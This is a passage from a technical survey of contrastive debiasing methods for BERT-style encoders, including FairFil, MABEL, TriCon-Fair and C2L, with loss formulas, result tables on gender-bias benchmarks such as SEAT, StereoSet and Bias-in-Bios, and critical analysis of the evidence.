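where $X$ is the original embedding, $C$ is the attribute and $e$ is a trained network. FairFil maximises the information that two filtered embeddings share, which can include gender. Simai and colleagues maximise information about the original embedding but rule out any dependence on gender, at least in the ideal version of the objective.

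Simai and colleagues approach this ideal by training a second network to reconstruct $X$ from $Z$ and the gender label together. Because the second network receives the gender directly, $Z$ does not need to store it, and a penalty discourages any remaining dependence of $Z$ on gender. They prove that perfect reconstruction and full independence would together give an embedding that keeps everything except gender. The proof assumes that the other information is independent of gender. Biographies violate that assumption, since most nurses are women, and they acknowledge that perfect erasure then conflicts with keeping everything else. On the Bias-in-Bios dataset, their method still preserved more information about occupation at a given level of gender leakage than the methods they compared it with, which did not include FairFil.

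### Bias and accuracy

Cheng and colleagues tested FairFil on pretrained BERT and on BERT fine-tuned for three tasks: classifying the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2), judging whether sentences are grammatical (CoLA), and deciding whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI). For the fine-tuned versions, they trained the filter on pretrained BERT, fixed the filter's weights, and then fine-tuned BERT with the filter on top. The table gives the score on each task and the average absolute SEAT effect size over six tests of gender bias, where 0 means no measured bias.

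| | BERT | Sent-Debias | FairFil, InfoNCE only | FairFil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAT, pretrained | 0.354 | 0.256 | 0.179 | 0.150 |
| SEAT, after SST-2 | 0.291 | 0.212 | 0.191 | 0.182 |
| SEAT, after CoLA | 0.181 | 0.217 | 0.141 | 0.120 |
| SEAT, after QNLI | 0.365 | 0.321 | 0.266 | 0.222 |
| SST-2 score | 92.7 | 89.1 | 91.7 | 91.6 |
| CoLA score | 57.6 | 55.4 | 56.5 | 56.5 |
| QNLI score | 91.3 | 90.6 | 91.0 | 90.8 |

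FairFil has the lowest average bias in all four settings and loses less accuracy than Sent-Debias on every task. (Cheng and colleagues label all the task scores as accuracy, but the CoLA figures are probably correlations, the usual measure for that dataset.)

The results behind the averages vary widely between SEAT tests. Three of the tests use first names, and three use words such as "man" and "woman".

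| SEAT test | Pretrained BERT | With FairFil | BERT after SST-2 | With FairFil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names, career and family | 0.477 | 0.182 | 0.036 | 0.218 |
| Words, career and family | 0.108 | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.377 |
| Words, maths and arts | 0.253 | 0.124 | 0.219 | 0.263 |
| Names, maths and arts | 0.254 | 0.082 | 1.153 | 0.099 |
| Words, science and arts | 0.399 | 0.204 | 0.103 | 0.127 |
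| Names, science and arts | 0.636 | 0.235 | 0.222 | 0.005 |
| Average | 0.354 | 0.150 | 0.291 | 0.182 |

On pretrained BERT, FairFil reduced the effect in all six tests. After fine-tuning on SST-2, it increased the effect in four of the six. The average still fell from 0.291 to 0.182 because one extreme value dropped from 1.153 to 0.099. The average of the other five tests rose from 0.118 to 0.198. After fine-tuning on each of the other two tasks, FairFil increased the effect in two of the six tests.

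Cheng and colleagues kept the filter fixed while fine-tuning BERT, which may explain part of this. The filter had learned to remove gender from the embeddings of pretrained BERT, but fine-tuning changed those embeddings. Because BERT is trained through the filter, it can also learn to encode gender in a form that the filter lets through if gender helps to predict the label. Some of the changes may be noise, since SEAT scores vary a great deal between runs.

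The improvement on pretrained BERT is hard to interpret without a control, because any new layer changes the cosine similarities that SEAT measures, and a filter with random weights might also change the score. Cheng and colleagues do not compare FairFil with an untrained filter or test whether a classifier can recover gender from the filtered embeddings. Only such a classifier would show whether the learned score function preserves gender in a form that SEAT misses.

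### What the CLUB term adds

On pretrained BERT, training with the InfoNCE term alone lowered the average effect from 0.354 to 0.179, and adding the CLUB term lowered it only a little further, to 0.150. The InfoNCE term therefore accounts for 86% of the total reduction. This is evidence against the InfoNCE term strongly rewarding gender, since the bias should then have stayed high until the CLUB term was added.

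The CLUB term lowered the average effect in all four settings, but across the 24 individual tests it lowered the effect in 15 and raised it in 9. It lowered the effect in all six tests on pretrained BERT but raised it in four of the six after CoLA.

He et al. describe the difference between 0.179 and 0.150 as marginal. They could not get the FairFil code, so they compared MABEL with their own version of FairFil, which leaves out the CLUB term. Its average effect was 0.188, close to the original 0.179, but some of the individual results were very different. The test of names with science and the arts gave 0.530 instead of 0.320, and the test of words with the same subjects gave 0.055 instead of 0.218. The standard deviation between their runs was as high as 0.147 for a single test. If the six tests varied independently, the average would have a standard deviation of about 0.04, larger than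 the 0.029 improvement from the CLUB term.

The deterministic swap could therefore explain why the CLUB term helps, but the benefit may be too small to need an explanation. If the benefit is real, a simpler explanation is that the CLUB term directly penalises information about gendered words, which would probably reduce bias whichever score the InfoNCE term used. He and colleagues tried a loss like FairFil's with cosine similarity as the score, but they used it to train a whole encoder on different sentences, so their result does not isolate the effect of the score.

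One could test this directly by training four filters on the same sentences, using either a learned score or cosine similarity, each with and without the CLUB term, and then running a leakage probe on each filter. If the InfoNCE term does reward encoding gender, the filter with the learned score and no CLUB term should leak the most, and adding the CLUB term should reduce leakage more for the learned score than for cosine similarity.

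## MABEL and TriCon-Fair: retraining the encoder itself

FairFil leaves BERT unchanged partly because training such an encoder from scratch takes so much compute. Continuing to train a finished encoder takes far less. MABEL, by He and colleagues, updates all of BERT's weights, which took under two hours on four graphics cards. FairFil uses the gender-swapped sentence as a positive, whereas MABEL uses it as a negative in one loss and only compares similarities in another.

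### MABEL's training pairs

MABEL, by He and colleagues, starts from the human-written inference data that supervised SimCSE uses. It takes the entailment pairs, in which one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise), and keeps the roughly 134,000 with a gendered word in at least one sentence. It then swaps the gendered words in both sentences, using the same short word list as Sent-Debias and FairFil. For example, "A man is rowing a boat" and "A man is on the water" become "A woman is rowing a boat" and "A woman is on the water". The swap preserves the entailment, so each example has two valid pairs.

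### The swapped hypothesis as a negative

The contrastive loss pulls each premise towards its own hypothesis. For example $i$ in a batch of $m$ examples, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}}^{(i)}=-\log\frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(p_i,h_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left(e^{\mathrm{sim}(p_i,h_j)/\tau}+e^{\mathrm{sim}(p_i,\hat h_j)/\tau}\right)}-\log\frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(\hat p_i,\hat h_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left(e^{\mathrm{sim}(\hat p_i,h_j)/\tau}+e^{\mathrm{sim}(\hat p_i,\hat h_j)/\tau}\right)}$$

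Here $p_i$ and $h_i$ are the embeddings of the premise and hypothesis, and $\hat p_i$ and $\hat h_i$ are those of the swapped versions. The sums run over the whole batch, including $j=i$, so the first denominator contains $\hat h_i$. This makes "A woman is on the water" a negative for "A man is rowing a boat". It is a hard negative because it differs from the positive in a single word.

Suppose the premise has a similarity of 0.80 to its own hypothesis and 0.75 to the swapped one. At SimCSE's temperature of 0.05, these two hypotheses alone give a loss of $\log(1+e^{-1})$, or 0.31. If the similarity to the swapped hypothesis falls to 0.60, the loss drops to 0.02. An encoder that ignored gender would give both hypotheses the same embedding, and the loss could not fall below log 2, or 0.69. So for pairs like this one, the contrastive loss trains the encoder to represent gender.

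He and colleagues expected the opposite, that the loss would draw together concepts with similar meanings but opposite genders. This may happen when the hypothesis has no gendered word, as in "Someone is on the water". The swap leaves such a sentence unchanged, and the researchers drop the duplicate from the denominator. The male and female premises then share the same positive, which indirectly pulls them together. The overall effect on gender depends on how many hypotheses contain a gendered word.

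### Equal similarities instead of equal embeddings

The alignment loss compares the similarity within the original pair to the similarity within the swapped pair:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AL}}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(\mathrm{sim}(\hat p_i,\hat h_i)-\mathrm{sim}(p_i,h_i)\right)^2$$

If an encoder associates nursing with women, the premise "She is a nurse on the night shift" and the hypothesis "She works in a hospital" might have a similarity of 0.85, and the version with "he" only 0.75. The loss is then 0.01, and it falls to zero when the two similarities are equal.

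This formula doesn't require "She is a nurse" to lie close to "He is a nurse". If an encoder rotated the embeddings of all sentences about women by a quarter turn, every similarity within a pair would stay the same and the alignment loss would be zero, but a classifier could easily read gender from the embeddings. MABEL thus uses counterfactuals in the third way. It lets gender stay in the embedding but discourages the encoder from connecting it with the person's job or anything else about them.

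This is a sensible aim for natural language inference, where a model must not infer "A man is on the water" from "A woman is rowing a boat". It is less suitable for a recruiter who wants to remove all gender information from the embedding.

### Masked-word prediction

The masked-word loss is BERT's original training objective, here applied to 15% of the tokens in every sentence. The total loss is

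$$\mathcal{L}=(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}}+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{AL}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{MLM}}$$

with $\alpha=0.05$ and $\lambda=0.1$. He and colleagues included masked-word prediction to preserve BERT's language ability, but it probably also reduces bias. Because it runs on both versions of each sentence, it amounts to ordinary counterfactual augmentation, in which "he" and "she" appear equally often with each occupation.

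That method can have a large effect without any contrastive loss. Hossain, Haque and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models*, continued BERT's masked-word training on gender-swapped text. They measured bias using the probabilities the model gives to gendered words in sentences about professions. The bias score fell from 1.27 to 0.08 for "he" and "she" and from 2.51 to 0.36 for "his" and "her". But the measure tests word pairs like those the swap balances, so it gives little evidence about other gender clues.

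### Removing one part at a time

He et al. retrained MABEL without each loss in turn and with other kinds of positive pair. As before, SS and CrowS-Pairs should be near 50, and LM and ICAT near 100. The last column is the share of Bias-NLI pairs that the model correctly labels neutral. BERT's share is 0.879.

| Version of MABEL | SS | LM | ICAT | CrowS-Pairs | Bias-NLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
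| Complete | 56.2 | 84.6 | 74.0 | 50.8 | 0.983 |
| No contrastive loss | 57.2 | 84.9 | 72.6 | 54.6 | 0.884 |
| No alignment loss | 57.3 | 85.0 | 72.6 | 54.2 | 0.890 |
| No masked-word prediction | 51.1 | 55.8 | 54.6 | 44.3 | 0.976 |
| Dropout copies as positives | 57.3 | 78.4 | 67.0 | 52.7 | 0.809 |
| Duplicate questions as positives | 57.9 | 76.9 | 64.6 | 53.1 | 0.938 |
| Contradictions as positives | 58.0 | 76.9 | 64.6 | 56.5 | 0.723 |

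Dropping either the contrastive or the alignment loss takes the Bias-NLI result nearly back to BERT's. On StereoSet, the same changes worsen SS by only about one point, and both scores remain well below BERT's 60.28. Masked-word prediction on balanced text is therefore a likely source of much of the StereoSet improvement, although the experiments do not include a version with that loss alone.

The alignment loss helps reduce bias even though it is a small part of the total loss. In the nurse example, it adds only 0.05 × 0.01, or 0.0005. Raising $\alpha$ from 0.01 to 0.05 lowered SS from 59.67 to 56.73, but raising it again to 0.1 didn't improve SS further and somewhat reduced language ability.

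With dropout copies, MABEL does worse on Bias-NLI than BERT without debiasing. Judging by the formulas, this may be because the premise and the hypothesis are now the same sentence. The similarity within a pair is then close to 1 whichever gender the sentence mentions, so the alignment loss has almost nothing to correct. Every hypothesis also contains a gendered word, so the swapped sentence is always a hard negative. As in the batch with two nurses, the encoder can lower the loss only by representing gender more strongly.

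Training on inference data alone also helps with Bias-NLI, since supervised SimCSE scored 0.951 without swapping. By that measure, about 70% of MABEL's gain over BERT needs no debiasing. The share is only about a quarter when measured by the average probability of the neutral label, which is 0.799 for BERT, 0.830 for SimCSE and 0.917 for MABEL.

He and colleagues also replaced the alignment loss with one that treats the swapped sentence as a plain positive, as in FairFil, but scores pairs by cosine similarity. The Bias-NLI score fell from 0.983 to 0.948. The difference was larger with frozen encoders, where the original alignment loss scored 0.853 and the replacement 0.737. This is not a clean test of positives against equal similarities, because the contrastive loss was still pushing premises away from the swapped hypotheses and may have worked against the replacement loss.

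### FairFil's near-perfect stereotype score

He and colleagues' version of FairFil, which omits the CLUB term, has an almost ideal SS of 50.93, but its LM of 44.85 is below the 50 expected from random guessing.

The low LM score probably comes from a mismatch with BERT's word-prediction layer, which StereoSet relies on. That layer was trained on BERT's own embeddings. FairFil's filter changes the embeddings and was trained without the prediction layer, so the layer receives inputs it wasn't trained to handle. The score need not be exactly 50, since a mismatched layer can still assign higher probabilities to some words than others.

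When MABEL is trained without masked-word prediction, its LM score also collapses, to 55.8, but it still labels 97.6% of the Bias-NLI pairs as neutral. The encoder still represents sentences well and has lost only its fit with the prediction layer.

FairFil also scores below BERT on other tasks. GLUE is a collection of language tasks, including judging grammar, sentiment and paraphrases, and researchers train the whole model further on each task before testing it. FairFil averages 80.9 on GLUE and BERT 81.8, a far smaller difference than the LM scores would suggest. However, this training can restore information that the filter had blocked. On seven classification tasks with frozen embeddings, FairFil averaged 80.57% and BERT 83.73%, so the filter does seem to lose some useful information.

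GLUE averages may also hide worse performance on particular sentences. Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2023), in *The Impact of Debiasing on the Performance of Language Models in Downstream Tasks*, compared debiased models on test data containing female, male and stereotypical words. They found that the standard benchmarks underestimated the effect of debiasing on every task.

### MABEL against the other methods

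The table shows He and colleagues' results for four debiasing methods applied to BERT. Context-Debias (2021) fine-tunes the encoder to remove gender directions from its hidden layers. The Bias-in-Bios row gives the root mean square gap, and the WinoBias rows give the difference in F1 between sentences that match a stereotype and those that contradict it.

| Test | BERT | Sent-Debias | Context-Debias | FairFil | MABEL |
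|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StereoSet SS | 60.28 | 59.37 | 59.35 | 50.93 | 56.92 |
| StereoSet LM | 84.17 | 84.20 | 85.42 | 44.85 | 84.80 |
| StereoSet ICAT | 66.86 | 68.42 | 69.45 | 44.01 | 73.07 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 57.25 | 52.29 | 58.01 | 49.03 | 50.76 |
| Bias-NLI, share neutral | 0.879 | 0.911 | 0.906 | 0.883 | 0.977 |
| Bias-in-Bios gap | 0.144 | 0.144 | 0.137 | 0.142 | 0.132 |
| WinoBias, world knowledge needed | 32.79 | 30.98 | 26.14 | 32.43 | 23.73 |
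| WinoBias, grammar sufficient | 12.48 | 11.44 | 9.57 | 14.03 | 3.41 |
| GLUE average | 81.8 | 79.4 | 79.4 | 80.9 | 82.0 |

MABEL is best or nearly best throughout. Its largest improvement is on the WinoBias sentences where grammar alone determines what the pronoun refers to. F1 on those that contradict a stereotype rose from 82.2 to 92.8, while ordinary coreference scores stayed the same. The CrowS-Pairs results are harder to interpret, partly because the test has so few gender pairs. He et al. also compare the probabilities of the words that differ, so a name's frequency can affect the score, which the original scoring was meant to avoid.

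He and colleagues left SEAT out of this comparison, and including it would reverse the ranking. MABEL's average effect size is 0.499, worse than BERT's 0.354 and FairFil's 0.188. MABEL's results support their doubts about the test, since its effect size on one of the six parts had a standard deviation of 0.488 across three runs. Still, a researcher who used only SEAT would have concluded that MABEL makes bias worse.

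On the biographies, no method reduced the gap much when the encoder's weights could change during the task, and MABEL cut it by only 1.2 percentage points. With the encoder frozen, MABEL cut BERT's gap by 4.1 points, from 0.200 to 0.159, whereas FairFil widened it to 0.225. Null-It-Out reduced it to 0.069, but accuracy fell from 79.6% to 72.4%. So MABEL reduces the embeddings' dependence on gender, but training the encoder on the occupation labels removes most of the benefit.

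### TriCon-Fair's triplets

Lyu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TriCon-Fair*, returned to the counterfactual as a plain positive. They also cover race and religion, and train models that generate text as well as BERT. Their training data are triplets built from CrowS-Pairs in three steps:

1. The more stereotypical sentence of a pair becomes the anchor, the text that training compares with the other two.
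2. The less stereotypical sentence, which differs only in the group it mentions, becomes the positive.
3. A language model rewrites the anchor as another stereotypical sentence, with some important element changed, such as the person's profession or ability. This becomes the negative.

For example, the anchor could be the CrowS-Pairs sentence about an unexpected discovery by a female astrophysicist. The positive has a male astrophysicist instead, and the negative might describe a woman who is bad at mathematics. If the negative mentions the same group as the anchor, gender misleads the encoder, because the encoder must push away the sentence with the same gender. The triplet should therefore weaken gender in the embedding and strengthen the other facts. However, the negatives come from a language model and the other sentences from people, so the encoder might also learn to recognise the model's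 style.

Lyu and colleagues call attention to a property of InfoNCE that they want to avoid. In that loss, the pull on the positive depends on where the negatives are. If the positive has a similarity of 0.6 and the only negative 0.2, the loss at a temperature of 0.05 is about 0.0003, so training stops pulling the positive closer. TriCon-Fair has a separate term for each:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Triplet}}=\log\left(1+e^{(m_p-s^+)/\tau}\right)+\beta\,\log\left(1+e^{(s^- - m_n)/\tau}\right)$$

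where $s^+$ and $s^-$ are the anchor's cosine similarities to the positive and the negative. The margins are $m_p=0.5$ and $m_n=0.2$, the temperature is 0.05, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the push. With a similarity of 0.6, the positive's term is 0.13 wherever the negative lies. At 0.8 it is only 0.002.

These margins make the two terms very unequal at the start of training. BERT's embeddings are crowded together, so an anchor and a counterfactual that differ in a word or two usually start with a similarity well above 0.8, which makes the pull practically zero. A negative with a similarity of 0.9 contributes about 14 times $\beta$. The push term probably causes most of the change in the embeddings, while the pull term mainly stops the counterfactual from drifting away as the embeddings spread out.

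The complete objective adds each model's ordinary language modelling loss with equal weight, for the same reason MABEL includes masked-word prediction. Without the language modelling loss, BERT's LM score fell to 80.10.

### TriCon-Fair's results

Lyu and colleagues tested the method on StereoSet. They report only two of the scores for the untreated seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, Meta's language model.

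| Model | Gender SS | Race SS | Religion SS | LM | ICAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 60.28 | 57.03 | 59.70 | 84.17 | 69.02 |
| BERT, TriCon-Fair | 55.68 | 56.82 | 57.13 | 82.89 | 72.05 |
| GPT-2 | 62.65 | 58.90 | 63.26 | 91.01 | 69.90 |
| GPT-2, TriCon-Fair | 55.43 | 57.33 | 58.31 | 90.58 | 77.86 |
| Llama 2 | 56.25 | 43.36 | – | – | – |
| Llama 2, TriCon-Fair | 52.53 | 45.47 | 56.12 | 92.48 | 89.95 |

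The improvement is clearest for gender, especially in GPT-2. Racial bias hardly changed in BERT. Both models stayed within 0.3 points of their original accuracy on two GLUE tasks, inference and film-review sentiment.

On gender alone, TriCon-Fair's ICAT on BERT is 82.89 × 44.32 / 50, or 73.5, compared with 73.07 for MABEL. The difference of 0.4 is too small to be meaningful, because a change of one standard deviation between MABEL's runs shifts ICAT by about 1.2. Lyu and colleagues print a lower ICAT for TriCon-Fair, 72.05, in the same column as MABEL's 73.07, but they calculate it from the average SS for gender, race and religion, while MABEL's figure covers only gender.

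The averaging also makes the Llama 2 result look better than it is. The model prefers stereotypes about gender and religion but anti-stereotypes about race. These opposite biases cancel out, so the average of 52.53, 45.47 and 56.12 is 51.37, close to the ideal of 50. Calculating ICAT for each attribute before averaging gives 84.4 instead of 89.95. TriCon-Fair still leads the other methods on Llama 2 by this measure, with Null-It-Out next at 82.0.

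A larger problem is that studies report different starting scores for Llama 2. *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the untreated model a gender SS of 70.60 and a race SS of 63.00, against 56.25 and 43.36 in the TriCon-Fair study. Its method generates prompts that differ only in the group mentioned and trains the model to predict the same words after each. This lowered the gender score to 55.45, which is a big improvement on its own baseline but almost none on TriCon-Fair's. Differences in model version or SS calculation could explain the different baselines, but until someone finds the cause, Llama 2 results from different papers cannot be compared.

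The test of the separate push and pull terms is also weak. When Lyu and colleagues replaced the triplet loss with a pairwise contrastive loss, gender SS rose from 55.68 to 57.12, but ICAT only fell from 72.30 to 72.19. In this comparison they report an LM of 84.17 for the complete method, the same as untreated BERT's, but in their main results they report 82.89.

Some of the gain from training on CrowS-Pairs may also not carry over to other text, because both CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet consist of short sentences in which American crowdworkers wrote down stereotypes. The study does not test on biographies, coreference or any other task that compares errors between groups.

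### Bias that returns in fine-tuning

The gap between frozen and fine-tuned results for MABEL fits a wider pattern. In *Debiasing isn't enough!*, Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2022) debiased each of seven BERT-family models in three separate ways, using Context-Debias, gender-swapped text and a higher dropout rate. All three methods lowered intrinsic scores such as StereoSet's. After fine-tuning, the debiased models were often more biased than the originals on biographies and inference, and were less biased only on sentence similarity.

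They also measured bias every 500 steps during fine-tuning, up to 5,500 steps. Bias rose on all three tasks, in both the original and the debiased models. They suggest that the training texts may contain biased associations and that the labels may add others, for example when an annotator marks "A woman is walking" as following from "A nurse is walking".

Kaneko and colleagues counted the gendered words in each dataset. The inference data had about 140,000 masculine words and 56,000 feminine ones, the biographies 35,000 and 21,000, and the similarity data 2,100 and 1,300. Bias rose in the most models after training on the inference data, which was the most unbalanced dataset. But it was also the largest, with 393,000 examples against 5,700 for similarity, so longer training could also explain the pattern.

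Liu, Afshari and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Task-agnostic Debiasing Through the Lenses of Intrinsic Bias and Forgetfulness*, tested the effects of the fine-tuning data's gender balance and size separately. They debiased BERT with gender-swapped text, then fine-tuned it on up to 10,000 examples, varying the share of sentences with words for women from none to all. Fine-tuning usually raised the StereoSet score, to about 55 at worst, and smaller training sets raised it less. The score seldom fell below the debiased model's score before fine-tuning, which they therefore describe as an approximate lower limit. On this evidence, debiasing the encoder first is still worthwhile, because the untreated model ended with a higher score.

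Liu and colleagues attribute the return of bias to forgetting, since fine-tuning overwrites what debiasing changed. They identified the attention heads where debiasing had reduced gender bias, then penalised changes to those heads during fine-tuning, which kept the final model closer to the limit.

MABEL's results on Bias-NLI and WinoBias, both measured after fine-tuning, suggest that some debiasing survives it. The MABEL paper proposes combining its method with one that debiases during fine-tuning. *Gender-tuning* (2023) takes that approach by masking and predicting gendered words while the model learns the task. A control experiment that masked random words instead improved accuracy but greatly increased SEAT bias for BERT on two of the tasks.

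### Contrastive losses that use attribute labels

Contrastive learning can also work during task training, without counterfactuals, if every training text has labels for both the task and the social attribute. The pairs are then real texts by or about different people. This can address clues that no word list contains, such as softball in a biography, because real biographies of men and women differ in those too.

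Shen, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Learning for Fair Representations*, used the supervised contrastive loss, in which every text with the same label is a positive:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{scl}}=-\sum_{i}\;\mathrm{mean}_{p\in P_i}\;\log\frac{e^{h_i\cdot h_p/\tau}}{\sum_{q\neq i}e^{h_i\cdot h_q/\tau}}$$

where $h_i$ is the embedding of text $i$, scaled to length 1, and $P_i$ is the set of other texts in the batch with its label. They calculate the same formula again with the attribute in place of the task label, which gives $\mathcal{L}_{\text{fcl}}$, and subtract it:

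$$\mathcal{L}=\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ce}}+\beta\,(\mathcal{L}_{\text{scl}}-\mathcal{L}_{\text{fcl}})$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ce}}$ is the usual classification loss. Subtracting the attribute loss reverses its effect, so texts with the same attribute move apart. Training pulls the biography of a female nurse towards that of a male nurse and pushes it away from that of a female surgeon. For two female nurses, the two losses pull in opposite directions.

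Shen and colleagues kept the text encoder fixed and trained two layers on top of it. The table compares ordinary training with their method. Leakage is how accurately a linear classifier recovers the attribute. All figures are percentages.

| Task and attribute | Accuracy | Gap between groups | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of tweets, dialect | 72.1 → 75.8 | 40.2 → 13.9 | 85.8 → 55.8 |
| Hate speech, author's age | 85.0 → 83.6 | 18.0 → 13.5 | 62.7 → 52.8 |
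| 28 occupations, gender | 82.2 → 81.7 | 16.7 → 16.8 | 99.2 → 75.2 |
| Nurse or surgeon, gender | 96.6 → 94.6 | 16.7 → 4.9 | 99.1 → 85.6 |

Debiasing improved accuracy on the tweet data because dialect is a spurious feature there, like a director's name. In the training set, 80% of tweets in African American English are happy and 80% of those in Standard American English are sad, but in the test set the two dialects are balanced.

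With 28 occupations, leakage fell by 24 points but the gap did not shrink, so an embedding can reveal less about gender without treating men and women more equally. Shen and colleagues think that a large number of classes makes the embeddings harder to separate, and the result for nurses and surgeons supports this. A random batch also contains fewer pairs with the same occupation when there are 28 to choose from, so the loss pulls a male and a female nurse together less often. Training the two layers with the contrastive losses alone reduced the gap to 7.4, but accuracy dropped to 56.6%. The researchers acknowledge that a nonlinear classifier might recover more information about gender than the leakage results show.

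Chi, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Conditional Supervised Contrastive Learning for Fair Text Classification*, aimed for equalized odds. This criterion requires that, among texts with the same true label, the prediction does not depend on the attribute. It allows more nurses than surgeons to be women, so a perfectly accurate classifier can satisfy it. In terms of mutual information, the embedding $Z$ should reveal nothing about the attribute $A$ once the label $Y$ is known. They prove that

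$$I(Z;A\mid Y)\approx I(Z';Z\mid Y)-I(Z';Z\mid A,Y)$$

where $Z'$ is the embedding of an augmented copy of the text, for example a translation into German and back. The error is at most $\varepsilon$, a bound on the uncertainty about $Z$ that remains when $Z'$ and $Y$ are known.

To reduce the right-hand side, Chi and colleagues lower the first term with the supervised contrastive loss on task labels. They raise the other with a contrastive loss that restricts the negatives:

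$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CS}}=-\sum_{i}\frac{1}{N_{a_i,y_i}-1}\log\frac{e^{f(x_i)\cdot f(x_i')/\tau}}{\sum_{k\neq i,\;a_k=a_i,\;y_k=y_i}e^{f(x_i)\cdot f(x_k)/\tau}}$$

$N_{a_i,y_i}$ is the number of texts in the batch with the same attribute and label as text $x_i$. For the biography of a female nurse, the positive is its augmented copy and the negatives are biographies of other female nurses. Gender does not distinguish the positive from the negatives, and Robinson and colleagues proved for images that an ideal encoder suppresses such features. Occupation does not distinguish them either, but the supervised loss keeps it in the embedding by pulling all nurses' biographies together.

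They trained BERT with both losses, froze it and then trained a classifier. Giving $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CS}}$ more weight narrowed the differences between groups but lowered F1, so a developer can choose the balance between the two. On the biographies, the method matched Null-It-Out, and its results varied less across five runs. On online comments, the task was to detect toxic language, and the attribute was whether the comment mentioned Black people. There, the differences between groups were smaller than Null-It-Out's at an F1 of about 0.58 but larger at an F1 between 0.62 and 0.64. The method's results were similar with different temperatures, batch sizes and augmentations, while Null-It-Out's changed drastically with how the researchers had trained the encoder beforehand.

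## C2L: separating causal words from spurious ones

A developer who wants to remove gender from an embedding can start from a list of gendered words, but no such list exists for film reviews, where any director, actor or genre may turn out to be a spurious feature. C2L, by Choi and colleagues, therefore searches each training text for a causal word, meaning one that decides the label, instead of listing the spurious ones. It then builds a contrastive pair by masking the causal word to make the negative and some other word to make the positive. This requires no editing by hand, but C2L finds the causal words with a classifier that may itself depend on spurious ones.

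### Finding a causal word

C2L begins by training BERT in the ordinary way to classify reviews. It then measures how sensitive this classifier's loss is to each word. For word $w_i$ in a text $x$ with label $y$, the measure is the length of the gradient,

$$g_i=\lVert\nabla_{w_i}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(x,y)\rVert_2$$

which is large if a small change to the word's input vector would change the loss a lot. To get one score per word for the whole dataset $D$, C2L averages the word's gradients within each text and adds up the averages:

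$$s(w)=\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\frac{1}{n_{w,x}}\sum_{i:\,w_i=w} g_i$$

where $n_{w,x}$ is the number of times $w$ occurs in $x$. The formula sums over texts instead of averaging, so a common word scores higher than a rare one with the same gradient.

A high score means that the classifier responds to a word, whether or not it should. In "This Spielberg film was wonderful", both "Spielberg" and "wonderful" may score highly. C2L therefore tests each text's words in order of score and stops at the first one that passes.

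To test whether "wonderful" is causal, C2L uses BERT's word prediction to find four substitutes that fit the sentence. This copy of BERT was not trained on the reviews, so the substitutes can include words that are rare or missing in the dataset. BERT predicts poor substitutes for a fully masked word, so C2L masks the word only partly, by averaging its input vector with the mask token's. The review classifier then labels the four new sentences. If it labels two positive and two negative, C2L treats the word as causal. For "wonderful", the substitutes might be "great", "good", "dull" and "terrible", which would pass this test. For "Spielberg", they might be four other directors, and all four sentences should stay positive.

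Choi and colleagues chose four substitutes by experiment, because with fewer the classifier's mistakes affected the result too much. The search multiplies the number of BERT runs by 15 to 20, which added about five hours to training on SST-2, but the search happens only once.

C2L makes two adjustments for natural language inference. First, it hides the other sentence in the pair while BERT suggests words, then restores it for the classifier. Otherwise, if the premise mentions males "playing" soccer and the hypothesis is "some men are ___ a sport", BERT will tend to copy "playing" from the premise, and the substitutes will lack variety. Second, C2L skips pairs labeled "neutral", since masking the decisive word in a pair already leaves it close to neutral. Four sentences cannot split evenly among three labels, and Choi and colleagues do not explain what counts as an even split in this task.

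### How much four substitutes help

Earlier methods judged whether a word was causal from a single altered sentence, so one wrong prediction could mislead them. The two-two split is harder to pass. If each substitute changes the predicted label with probability $p$, a word passes a one-substitute test with probability $p$. With four independent substitutes, exactly two must change the label, which can happen in six ways, so the word passes with probability $6p^2(1-p)^2$.

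| Word | Substitutes that change the label | Passes with one substitute | Passes with a two-two split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not causal, classifier wrong 10% of the time | 10% | 10% | 4.9% |
| Causal | 20% | 20% | 15.4% |
| Causal | 50% | 50% | 37.5% |
| Causal | 90% | 90% | 4.9% |

For a causal word whose substitutes change the label half the time, the odds over a non-causal word improve from 5 to 1 to nearly 8 to 1, but C2L misses more causal words. The rule behaves oddly in the last row, where nearly every substitute reverses the label. The word is plainly causal, but the split is usually 4 to 0 or 3 to 1, so C2L rejects it as often as a non-causal word. This should be rare in practice, because the partial masking favours substitutes that resemble the original word.

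The calculation assumes that the classifier's errors are independent, but a biased classifier's errors follow a pattern. Suppose BERT replaces "Spielberg" in a lukewarm review with two directors whose films got good reviews in the training data and two whose films got bad ones. A classifier that has learned to use directors' names may label two of the new sentences positive and two negative. "Spielberg" then passes as a causal word, and it would pass again with other replacement names of the same kind.

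Suppose the classifier's 10% error rate comes entirely from one in five non-causal words, and half the substitutes for each of these words change the label. The two-two split then passes 7.5% of non-causal words instead of 4.9%, so it removes only a quarter of the single test's mistakes instead of half. These spurious words pass 37.5% of the time, as often as causal words do. The ranking adds to the problem because it uses gradients from the same classifier, so it tends to put the words the classifier wrongly relies on at the top of the list.

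Correlated errors are not always harmful. If the classifier calls the review positive with "Spielberg" and negative with all four substitutes, the substitutes agree and C2L correctly rejects the name as causal. The test fails when the classifier's prediction varies from one substitute to another.

### Training on masked copies

Once C2L has chosen "wonderful", the negative is "This Spielberg film was" followed by a mask token, which leaves the verdict open. The positive masks one of the other words, such as "film". C2L then continues to train the classifier with a margin loss instead of InfoNCE:

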